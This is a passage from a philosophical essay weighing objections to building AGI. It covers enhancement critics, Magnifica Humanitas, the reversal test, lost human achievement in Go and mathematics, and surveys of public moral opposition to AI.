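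To apply Sandel's view to AGI, an opponent has to argue that wanting AGI shows a refusal to accept the limits of human intelligence. This is a further step, because a computer is not a gift that somebody refuses to accept, and Sandel has nothing against telescopes or calculators. The claim may be true of some developers, but others want money or a treatment for a sick relative. Some people hope that a superintelligence will take over decisions that humans make badly, which is closer to giving up mastery than to seeking it.

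### Magnifica Humanitas

Unlike these earlier critics, Pope Leo XIV was writing about AI. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour.

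Leo wants to disarm AI, but he writes that this "does not mean rejecting technology", so it is a mistake to cite him as an enemy of AI in general. One can agree with him and still oppose AGI, just as many supporters of nuclear power oppose nuclear weapons. A Catholic who thinks nobody should build AGI needs a more specific argument, and the Church's teaching on human limits is an obvious place to look for one.

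In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, which the encyclical cites and whose publication Leo approved, the International Theological Commission rejects two simple responses to human weakness, ignoring it while trusting blindly in scientific discoveries and resigning oneself to every limitation. It therefore accepts that people may fight disease and poverty, but it condemns the dream of an evolutionary leap in which humans use technology to "create" themselves beyond the limits of their nature. It calls the transhumanist quest for immortality "both naive and arrogant". It treats posthumanism separately, as the view that there is no human form worth preserving and no firm boundary between people and machines, and regards this view as a kind of escapism.

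These theologians describe humans as beings who know they are finite and long for the infinite, and they believe God will satisfy this longing. Unlike Kass, they do not think death is good for people. They disagree with transhumanists about who can overcome death and how. In their view, being human is a gift from God, and a person who tries to manufacture her own fulfilment turns away from the God who offers it.

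Someone who does not believe in God can accept little of this. Sandel says we can speak of gifts without assuming a giver, since we can admire an athlete's gift without deciding where it came from. But the theologians' argument depends on the giver, because without God's promise a person who turns down a longer life gets nothing in its place. The Argentine cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernandez (2026), who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, calls paragraphs 118 to 130 of the encyclical its "most theological" part and says they concern the highest level of spiritual life, where people say yes to God. Even a sound religious argument can't show unbelievers that they have a reason to refuse AGI.

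The International Theological Commission also gives a reason that unbelievers can share. It warns that dreams of technological self-creation rest on an individualistic view of people and leave the outcome to the market, which often harms those with few opportunities. This objection is mainly about who benefits, so fair access to the technology would answer much of it.

Even for believers, this teaching falls well short of justifying a ban on AGI. It supports real improvements in people's living conditions and opposes attempts to replace humanity. An AGI might design a malaria vaccine, which the teaching would support, or copy minds onto computers in pursuit of immortality, which it would oppose. The teaching can therefore guide people in using an AGI, but they can't apply it to the decision to build one until they know what the builders want it for.

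### A mixed inheritance

Fernandez observes that the encyclical's title calls humanity magnificent even though its text acknowledges a terrible capacity for evil. A similar observation is central to the American philosopher Allen Buchanan's reply to critics of enhancement. In "Human Nature and Enhancement" (2009), he argues that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, so altering it is not wrong in itself. If people are naturally inclined to distrust outsiders, for example, a change that made them less hostile would improve human nature.

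A critic might say that the good and bad in human nature are too closely connected to separate, and some traits are connected in this way. A single copy of the gene variant behind sickle-cell disease protects people against malaria, and a person without jealousy might also love less intensely. Buchanan replies that there is no reason to think all of human nature is so closely connected that removing any of the bad would ruin the good. He also denies that people would lose their standard of what is good if they changed their nature. We already judge human nature when we call cruelty natural and wrong, so our standard must come from something other than human nature.

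Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) focuses on what people might become. Kass had written that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanising, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. Bostrom answers that what nature gives us is sometimes harmful, such as cancer, dementia and ageing. He argues that whether a change degrades someone depends on what it gives and takes away, not on whether the result is still typical of the species.

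He distinguishes dignity as a moral status that everyone has equally from dignity as a kind of excellence that people can have to different degrees, such as composure under pressure. He sees no reason why enhanced people should lack either. He also points out that human nature in a broad sense has already changed. People who read, live in cities and earn money might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, but they have not lost their moral status by living this way.

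Buchanan and Bostrom argue persuasively against the view that a change is bad just because it departs from the human norm. Their arguments do less to answer Habermas, who can agree that the human inheritance has both good and bad parts and still deny that parents may decide which parts their children receive. The bad parts also don't show that anyone, or any AGI, would know how to improve the inheritance. They give us a reason to seek expert help with specific flaws, but not to let an agent we know little about rapidly remake human nature as a whole.

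### The reversal test for length of life

Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord suspected that many people oppose enhancement mainly because of status quo bias, a preference for whatever they are used to. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers, one of which had a more reliable and more expensive supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same options, and most people in each group preferred roughly what they already had.

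In "The Reversal Test" (2006) they proposed a way to detect the bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If she has no explanation, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord mainly had intelligence in mind, but length of life is easier to measure:

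1. Suppose that people now live in good health to at most about 100, and a treatment would raise this to 150. The critic thinks the change would be bad.
2. Ask her about a change that would lower it to 50. She will almost certainly think that this is bad as well.
3. Her view is then that a limit of 100 is better than either alternative. If *V*(*L*) is how good it is for people to live to age *L*, she believes that *V*(50) < *V*(100) > *V*(150), so the best limit must lie somewhere between 50 and 150.
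4. Ask her why it should lie there and not at, say, 400.

Kass's reasons don't resolve the last question. If a deadline makes people serious, a lifespan limit of 50 years should make them more serious. He would have to show that the benefits of a deadline outweigh the value of extra years when the limit is 150 but not when it is 100. Natural selection favours genes that spread, whether or not their carriers enjoy old age, so it did not set the present limit for people's benefit.

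Bostrom and Ord allow several kinds of explanation. A trait may be a delicate adaptation, or changing it may be expensive or disruptive, carry unpredictable risks, or benefit some people while harming others. For example, longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers and might keep dictators in power for a century. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but most concern side effects, so someone who relies on them is no longer arguing that a short life is valuable in itself.

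A second version, the double reversal test, sets aside some of the drawbacks of change. Suppose a virus makes everyone age faster and would cut the limit on human lifespan from 100 years to 50. Scientists find a permanent, inheritable treatment that adds 50 years, restoring the limit to 100, and nearly everyone is glad to take it. Generations later, the virus is about to die out, which will raise the limit to 150. People could take another treatment to bring it back to 100. If they should not, it is hard to see why adding 50 years today would be wrong.

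The critic might object that taking years from people who expect them is worse than never giving them. That is probably right, but newborns have no such expectations, and few parents would have a doctor shorten their baby's life by 50 years so that the child could benefit from an earlier deadline. Someone who would choose this passes the test and shows that her view of mortality is not just a preference for the familiar.

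The test supports a longer life than people have now, but not an endless one. Raising the limit on lifespan from 100 to 150 years could be good, and so could raising it from 150 to 200, even if more years would be bad past some age. The test doesn't apply to whether people should die at all, because that question has only two answers and so there is no change in the opposite direction to compare.

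### Whether the test works for AGI

AGI has the same difficulty. At the moment, an AGI either exists or it doesn't, and there cannot be less AGI than none. An opponent who thinks building one would be bad has judged one change, without also saying that the opposite change would be bad.

One could apply the test to AI capability in general by asking opponents of AGI whether the world would be better with less capable AI than it has now. Some would say yes, and the test is no objection to their view. Others want to keep today's chatbots but go no further, and they have to explain why progress should stop here. They can reply that today's tools leave people in charge and that an AGI might not. This is a good reason for a limit somewhere below AGI, though not necessarily at today's level. Someone who wanted AI to stop at its 2024 level in 2024, but at its 2026 level in 2026, is probably defending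 what they are used to.

The explanation from risk is also much stronger here than for length of life. If longer lives prove to be a mistake, people can refuse the treatment or stop giving it to their children, but they may be unable to reverse the launch of a superintelligence. The greater danger of going too far is therefore a sufficient answer to Bostrom and Ord, but it is an instrumental answer and does not show that human limits matter for their own sake.

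The double reversal test has the same problem. Suppose a disease made everyone less intelligent, and people built an AGI to do the thinking they no longer could. When the disease ended, they might prefer to switch the AGI off, because they could again manage without it and would no longer have to accept its dangers. If so, their approval of the AGI during the emergency is no reason to build one now.

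Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for claims about overall consequences. Habermas objects to the relationship between designer and child, and a moral constraint on that relationship isn't a bias just because it favours the status quo. Someone who shared Cohen's preference for existing valuable things wouldn't be embarrassed to fail the test either, because that preference is deliberate.

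### AGI without enhancement, and enhancement without AGI

Even a sound objection to altering human nature counts against AGI only as far as AGI makes the alteration more likely. Let *e₁* be the probability that people will substantially redesign themselves if somebody builds an AGI, and *e₀* the probability that they will do so if nobody does. The part of the danger that AGI adds is

*e₁* − *e₀*

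If *e₁* is 80 per cent and *e₀* is 50 per cent, a ban on AGI lowers the probability by 30 percentage points, but most of it remains.

The chance that human nature will change without AGI is not small, because people can already alter human biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Further work on embryos, drugs and brain implants could continue under a ban on AGI. The ban might even encourage enhancement. If Bostrom has described their plan correctly, Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time gained by a ban to produce genetically engineered geniuses. That would conflict with the aims of anyone who opposes AGI in order to keep human nature as it is.

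The first number depends on laws as well as technology. A country could use an AGI for physics and farming while still banning embryo editing, as many countries do now. An AGI would put pressure on such laws by making enhancement cheaper and more effective, and it could give people a new reason to want enhancement. Elon Musk has promoted the brain implants of his company Neuralink partly as a way for humans to keep up with AI. If most people felt they had to enhance themselves to stay employable, a right to refuse would not protect them much.

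If a government could enforce a ban on AGI but not a ban on enhancement, opposing AGI might be the best way to protect human nature. Otherwise, banning enhancement directly would be more precise, and would leave people free to use AGI for things that critics of enhancement accept, such as curing malaria.

The link is closer for the human condition. People could come to depend on AGI for care and advice even in a country that banned every enhancement, because the dependence comes from using AGI. The complaint about attitude doesn't require a causal link, but it has the weakness that Kamm identified, and it condemns only those builders who have the attitude.

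### Accepting the human condition

In January 2024 a user called H.F. asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about extinction from AI, why not simply accept the human condition as it was before anyone took smarter-than-human AI seriously. H.F. imagined a world in which nobody develops AGI, or governments ban or limit it. Humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, and everyone grows up, ages and dies within about a century. Most effective altruists H.F. had asked thought such a future was undesirable or at least less than ideal.

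The question combines several proposals that people could accept separately. Of the eight features, two concern AI, four concern human bodies and minds (no uploading, no radical life extension, no transhumanist projects and death within about 100 years), and two concern whether humans remain dominant and never meet a greater intelligence. Someone could want to ban AGI and cure ageing, or to build AGI and leave human bodies alone. A reader who dislikes the combination may be objecting only to dying by about 100, so the reaction H.F. reported is weak evidence of what effective altruists think about a world without AGI.

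The reasons in the post are also mostly instrumental. H.F. recommends acceptance as an "antidote" to the risks of AGI, arguing that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. On this argument, a mortal life without AGI is worth accepting for the sake of safety, and there would be no reason to accept it if AGI were safe. Kass or Jonas would have to add that such a life has value of its own. One reply on the forum argued in the opposite direction, stressing how valuable a future with very large populations could be. Like Bostrom's calculation for future generations, this is a reason to avoid extinction but not necessarily to ban AGI permanently.

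On 15 January, after discussing the post with readers and others, H.F. added a note saying that he or she no longer thought it realistic to halt technological progress forever, and had begun to doubt that even a long pause in AI development was feasible. H.F. had originally asked readers to ignore practicality and consider the philosophical question, which this change of mind does not settle. Someone can think that the old human condition would have been the best one to keep and also that nobody can keep it. But if nobody can prevent AGI, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and people who value the old kind of human life have to work out how much of it they could still choose to live in a world with AGI.

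## Loss of purpose and achievement

Even if a village doctor refused every enhancement, machines could still diagnose her patients better than she did. Some people think she would then lose something valuable, even if she were healthy, rich and content.

A doctor replaced by AGI might lose her income, but the state could replace it out of the wealth that AGI created. She might also lose her sense of purpose. The best-case test sets both problems aside, but not the loss of achievement. Suppose the doctor keeps her job, her salary and her sense of purpose, but a machine checks all her decisions and corrects the bad ones without her knowing. She no longer saves anybody, because her patients would do just as well without her.

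If only experiences matter, someone who merely feels that she has achieved something has lost nothing. Robert Nozick challenged this view with his best-known thought experiment. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things as well as feel as if they had done them.

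### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely and everyone used it well. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because nobody would need human effort for any practical purpose. Most earlier utopias were less extreme because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, their inhabitants still had problems and just handled them better.

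Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people have no jobs to do but still have practical reasons to do other things, such as running to keep fit or studying to learn a language. He regards this as a fairly superficial problem. Aristocrats and pensioners have often lived well without jobs. Deep redundancy removes those practical reasons too. Tiny robots in the bloodstream could keep the runner fit while she slept, and a machine might put the language straight into the student's brain.

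The same reasoning applies to anything people do only to get a result. If a machine supplies that result at once, they have no reason left to do the activity. The exception is when the result includes the person's own effort. For example, a climber who wants to climb a mountain doesn't get what she wants if a machine carries her to the summit.

Bostrom suggests several things that could make life worthwhile in such a world, including pleasure, rich experiences such as absorption in beauty, activities people enjoy for their own sake, goals they adopt deliberately, and ties to other people and their traditions. Pleasure and beauty would help someone who had lost the feeling of purpose, but they don't answer the doctor's complaint. Goals and ties do more, because some of them call for things a machine can't supply. If a girl wants a song that her father wrote for her, a better song from a machine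 won't do, so he has a real reason to write one. The doctor doesn't have a reason of this kind, because the patients just want to recover.

In a review of the book, Chace doubts that anyone will ever reach a solved world, since every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. New problems may well keep appearing, but they would make humans useful only if humans were better than machines at solving some of them.

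### Achievement and games

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its result. Winning a lottery is not an achievement, because it is not difficult and takes no skill.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* that automation threatens achievement at work. Philosophers already discuss responsibility gaps, where an autonomous machine does harm and nobody is fully to blame. An achievement gap is the inverse, where something good happens and nobody has earned the credit. For example, a radiologist who approves a machine's correct diagnoses all day may be legally required, but her part has become too easy to be much of an achievement.

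Achieving less in one job doesn't mean achieving less overall. A biologist who no longer has to count cells may make discoveries she would never have had time for. But this depends on people having harder work to move on to, and an AGI would leave very little of it.

John Danaher has also defended the more hopeful view, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), that people could flourish in a world without work partly by playing games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but she uses clubs because she wants the activity that the rules make possible. Suits thought that people with no unmet needs would spend their lives playing games, and that even building a house or doing science would become a game for someone who chose to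 do it the hard way.

Games can easily meet Bradford's definition, but they don't replace everything the doctor has lost. The philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees that games are valuable because they are difficult, but thinks a difficult activity is better if its goal also matters in its own right, as curing malaria does. Suits had doubts too. The hero of his book, a grasshopper, has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that a life of only games is hardly worth living.

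### Go after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have lived with far better machine players for ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019. According to CNN (2019), he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one he would not be at the top, because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

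That complaint is about rank, and it is not obvious why a machine's rank should matter, since cars haven't spoiled sprinting and chess players still compete for a world title. But Lee has also given other reasons. In a 2024 interview reprinted in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing". The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports his view that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this has vanished. 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, connects his retirement with a change in what it meant to be a Go professional, and quotes him on the part he had expected to play in advancing the game. A champion who sees that as his role loses more than his rank when a machine can advance the game faster.

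Human Go play nevertheless improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman program, to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and the chance after the human's. If those chances were 55 and 52 per cent, the human move scored 97. Scores barely rose for 66 years, then climbed sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

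Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that started a new sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so novel moves scored almost as well as the rest. Memorising the machine's moves can't fully explain the improvement, because scores also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also rose after move 20, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

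*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, interprets the same data as showing that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. A gain of 0.6 points sounds small, but the study covers the first 60 moves, of which each player makes 30. If one player gained 0.6 points on every move and her opponent gained nothing, her chance of winning would rise by very roughly 18 percentage points. That is a substantial improvement in the opening, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the game.

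People also dispute whether players have become less creative. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now reproduce AI moves instead of developing their own style, and that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. The 37 per cent figure is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because about 40 per cent of the human moves since 1950 in the larger study also matched KataGo's choice. However, the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

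In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that nobody could currently beat AI in an even game. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, says that some of the features KataGo uses in handicap games had been turned down. The performance was still remarkable, and the commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with three stones. Lee has become more positive too. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) quotes him as saying that Go shows how quickly people's abilities rise as they understand and learn from AI.

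So people can still achieve things in a field where machines are far better, at least if they keep the machines out of the contest. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has fixed rules and a single reward for winning. A player also has to choose the moves herself for the win to be hers, so Shin would have achieved nothing if he had let KataGo choose his. Medicine and science are different because the result matters whoever produces it. A surgeon who hands over to a better machine still gives her patient what he wanted, and if she insists on operating for the sake of the achievement, she puts him at greater risk.

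### What mathematicians want to keep

Pure mathematics is somewhere between Go and medicine. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers solving or making progress on 372 families of open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, an essay by a mathematician, cautions that OpenAI has already retracted some of its papers, and that people will need time to become confident in a proof of roughly 250,000 pages.

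Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems from his own area among OpenAI's results and cried. Unlike a Go player, who can start another game, a mathematician who hoped to be the first to prove a conjecture permanently loses that chance once an AI proves it.

Others think the point of mathematics is understanding, not being first. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. On this view, a proof that nobody understands leaves most of the work undone, and a machine cannot do a person's understanding for her.

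The results so far differ greatly in how much people can learn from them. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two of Alpöge's earlier findings. Mathematicians soon understood one, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem wrongly. The other, a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, came with no indication of how anyone had reached it. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says in the same article that the AI proofs she has examined bury the ideas. Extracting those ideas would be an achievement, since the work is difficult and worthwhile, but people may not be the ones doing it for long, because a machine that explained its proofs clearly would take over much of that work too.

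Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, compares mathematics with chess, which people still play and enjoy although computers are better at it. Idrissi, who uses AI in his own research, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. Duminil-Copin recovered quickly from his shock, and said that people whose house has been destroyed will naturally cry but can build another just as beautiful. He also warned that people could lose their identity as beings who think.

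These are the opinions of a few prominent people in an alarming year, and it is hard to separate their sense of lost meaning from worries about money and status. Revue21's *Maths et IA* finds some wounded pride among mathematicians, and a fear that the mathematics they fell in love with as children will never be the same. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he and other mathematicians fear for their jobs.

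### Weighing achievement against cures

AlphaGo upset Lee Sedol's career even though it could only play Go. The objection from lost achievement therefore applies to any machine that outperforms people at something worth doing, including the specialised tools that some opponents of AGI prefer. A narrow program that cured cancer would leave cancer researchers with as little to discover as an AGI that did the same. But AGI could cause this loss across every field. Lee is now a professor, but if machines outperformed people at everything, people would have no other important work to move to.

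That would be a real loss, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it. If AGI led to cures that prevented 1 per cent of the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom counts, it would save 1,700 people a day, or about 620,000 a year. A scientist who wanted to hold back the cures so that she could discover one herself would be asking patients to die for her career. Finding a cure is a great achievement largely because it saves lives, so it would also be inconsistent to want people to go on dying until a human finds it.

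The objection is therefore too weak to justify a ban on AGI if AGI would bring cures that people could not otherwise have. It better supports limits on how people use AGI. After AGI had cured the worst diseases, letting it write every song and settle every conjecture would benefit people much less, and the loss of achievement might then matter more. Go tournaments already exclude machines without harming anyone else, and other communities could do the same without a law.

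In mathematics, such limits would soon do harm. Nautilus gives the example of compressed sensing, a technique from the mid-2000s that lets MRI scanners build sharper images from fewer scans, so that patients no longer have to lie still for half an hour. A rule against machine proofs would delay advances like this, and nobody can tell beforehand which theorems will be useful. Juhász would preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but would not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Universities could follow his advice by rewarding students for explaining results as well as for finding them.

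None of this would make the village doctor necessary again. A society could do that only by giving her patients worse care than it is able to provide, and she would not want that if she cares about them.

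## What opponents of AGI give as their reasons

Most people who oppose AI have never read Sparrow or Bostrom, and many give several reasons at once. Someone might mention lost jobs, wasted water and human dignity without saying which matters most. Psychologists have tried to find out which reasons matter most by asking opponents what would change their minds. They have mostly asked about AI that people already use, so their results are only indirect evidence about AGI. Campaigners and politicians have written about AGI itself, but they write to win support and may leave out the reasons that moved them most.

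### Opponents whom no benefit would persuade

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and their colleagues, reports four studies. A 2026 podcast, *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, lists it as a manuscript under review. To moralize AI is to treat it as a matter of right and wrong, not just of benefits and drawbacks. The first study looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was about as moralized as genetically modified food and vaccines. Another version of the paper reports surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. But a headline can use moral language without making a principled objection, as when it condemns chatbots for the harm they do to children.

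The next studies asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI, such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 per cent of people opposed them, depending on the use. Most of these opponents showed three signs that psychologists associate with moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity: they would object however large the benefits and however small the risks.
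- Quantity insensitivity: they think a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot of it.
- Universalism: they think it would be wrong even in a place where everybody accepted it.

Even so, people with absolute objections are a minority of the public. If 60 per cent of opponents were insensitive to consequences, they would be about 4 per cent of the public for the least opposed use and 26 per cent for the most opposed. Yoel Inbar, one of the co-authors, had earlier found much wider opposition to genetically modified food. In a 2016 study with Sydney Scott and Paul Rozin, 64 per cent of Americans opposed it, and 71 per cent of the opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits.

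Consequence insensitivity is a stricter standard than principle. It combines the best-case test with the trade-off test, because people are asked to imagine both smaller risks and larger benefits. Only someone with an absolute constraint would still object. Suppose a person thinks AI art makes the world worse, but would accept it in exchange for enough cures. Her objection is principled because it is based on final value, but her answers to these questions would classify it as pragmatic.

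Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying attitude explained people's answers better than separate judgements about each use. Someone who objected to AI art was more likely to object to AI lawyers too, although the two have different risks. The researchers take this as a sign of a general moral sentiment. The pattern could also come from distrust of the companies that make these products, or from a principle that applies to all the uses, such as Weizenbaum's rule against substituting machines for people where respect and understanding matter.

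In the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later to do a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher, which is a typical distance from the average, used AI 42 per cent less. So the scores predict what people do, at least when little is at stake. The study doesn't show that moral conviction caused the refusals, because people who had found AI unreliable might both score higher and use it less.

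### Whether these answers are rationalizations

People who moralized AI usually defended their view in practical terms. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that moral attitudes shape later rationalizations. On this account, a man might feel that AI art is wrong, look for a reason and settle on copyright. If artists then received royalties, he would find another reason.

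That probably describes some people, but the evidence also fits people who have two reasons. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to kill animals may talk to a colleague about methane because the colleague cares about the climate and not about cows. She isn't rationalizing if she believes both arguments. Opponents of AI have a similar motive to talk about water and jobs, since a listener who doesn't share their principle may still care about those.

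Some respondents may also doubt the assumption that AI is safe and beneficial. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, without harm. Many people condemned this but struggled to say why, and Haidt concluded that their intuition came before their reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants didn't accept that nobody would be harmed. Someone who has heard technology companies promise benefits for years may likewise answer a question about beneficial AI as if it were about AI in general.

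Survey respondents also give up nothing by saying that no benefit would be enough. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who described a value as absolute often made exceptions when asked to think of counterexamples. An opponent of AI lawyers might make an exception if an AI lawyer could free an innocent prisoner whom no human lawyer would represent. Her first answer would then have expressed either how strongly she felt or a constraint with a threshold she had never had to think about.

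The blog post *why smart people make weak arguments* claims that intellectuals and artists who criticize AI seize on whatever argument is available because they are anxious about their livelihoods and angry at technology companies. But an argument can be good even if an angry person uses it. Supporters of AI also have motives, including money, and in a fair study, researchers would ask them what harm would change their minds.

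In an essay that followed the research, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. Surveys can show that someone would object to AI whatever its benefits, but they can't show whether the objection is reasonable. A well-founded objection to slavery would also hold whatever the benefits.

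### Risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 uses and treatments of AI. Each of 589 Americans considered 12 of them. For each one, participants ticked any of five qualities that applied (it is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural or reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

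Average ratings of risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability between uses, while all five qualities together explained 91.4 per cent. People therefore seem to care about more than risk and benefit, which is some evidence that they have principled objections. For uses by organizations, the statistical model predicts an acceptability rating 2.6 points lower if everyone calls a use unnatural than if nobody does. The corresponding drop for risk is 1.6 points.

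The 91.4 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because it concerns averages over many people, and individuals disagree much more. People may also tick "unnatural" simply because they dislike something. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the views of those who accepted each use and those who rejected it, and the five qualities then explained 46.6 per cent. The word "unnatural" also leaves the objection unclear. One person may mean that a robot lover degrades human relationships, and another that it will make people lonely.

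Some of the questions were about what people may do to an AI, and a few of these resemble the disputes about servant minds and about Emma.

| Use or treatment of AI | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Called it risky | Called it beneficial | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 19% |
| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 | 29% | 39% | 38% |
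| Treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property | 3.65 | 28% | 52% | 38% |
| Deceiving an AI about its intended use during development | 2.44 | 59% | 30% | 26% |
| Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 62% |

The five qualities can't explain the gap between the second and third rows. The model for treatments of AI predicts that the shutdown will score only about 0.2 points higher than owning the AI, but it scores 1.6 points higher. Perhaps people want to be able to switch off any machine, for safety, yet dislike the idea of buying and selling something with a mind like ours. That would be a principled objection on the AI's behalf, like Bales's. This interpretation rests on one pair of questions, though, and the rating for ownership is close to neutral.

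People with more experience of AI also tended to accept more uses of it, though nobody has experience of living with an AGI. If experience causes acceptance, some of today's objections may fade, but the link could also arise because people who already like a use are more likely to try it.

### Jobs, weapons and courts

Simon Friis and James Riley, of Harvard Business School, came closer to the best-case test. Their working paper, "Performance or Principle", distinguishes concerns that fade as the technology improves from objections that persist however capable it becomes (quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, 2026). They collected 23,570 ratings from Americans, covering 940 occupations.

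Friis and Riley found that people supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with present technology, and 58 per cent if AI did the work better and more cheaply than humans. About 12 per cent remained off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant, so most of the resistance was about performance. The off-limits occupations included work in caring, therapy and religious leadership, as Weizenbaum would have expected. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single job.

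Even the 12 per cent may include some objections that are not moral. According to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley advises companies to consider where the public most values a "personal touch". A widow who wants a human priest at her husband's funeral may not mind if her neighbour chooses a machine. That is a personal preference, whereas the belief that no machine should conduct any funeral is a moral objection.

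Surveys about autonomous weapons have a similar problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. It treats opposition based on results, such as civilian deaths, as separate. Yet a person could call the weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill civilians. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the number of expected deaths and see whether her answer changed.

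In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Alex Chan and Melisa Kurtis (2026) registered a plan for an experiment that would ask about 1,500 Americans to choose between humans and AI as judges or in control of weapons. Some participants consider a fully autonomous AI, and others consider one that a human can overrule. The AI first performs exactly as well as the humans. It then improves in steps from 1 per cent to as much as 100 per cent, and the researchers record when each person switches to supporting it. Someone who refuses at every step, for every kind of improvement, is called a "never-switcher".

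The plan also includes a test in which participants can give up part of a 75-cent bonus to change a $100 donation. The researchers have set aside the money for a group that campaigns against AI weapons or works for civil rights in the courts. Only one person's choice will count. If only that person receives the bonus, giving up all of it costs each participant a twentieth of a cent on average, so the test may reveal little beyond what participants say. The registry entry, dated 18 May 2026, lists the study as in development and gives no results.

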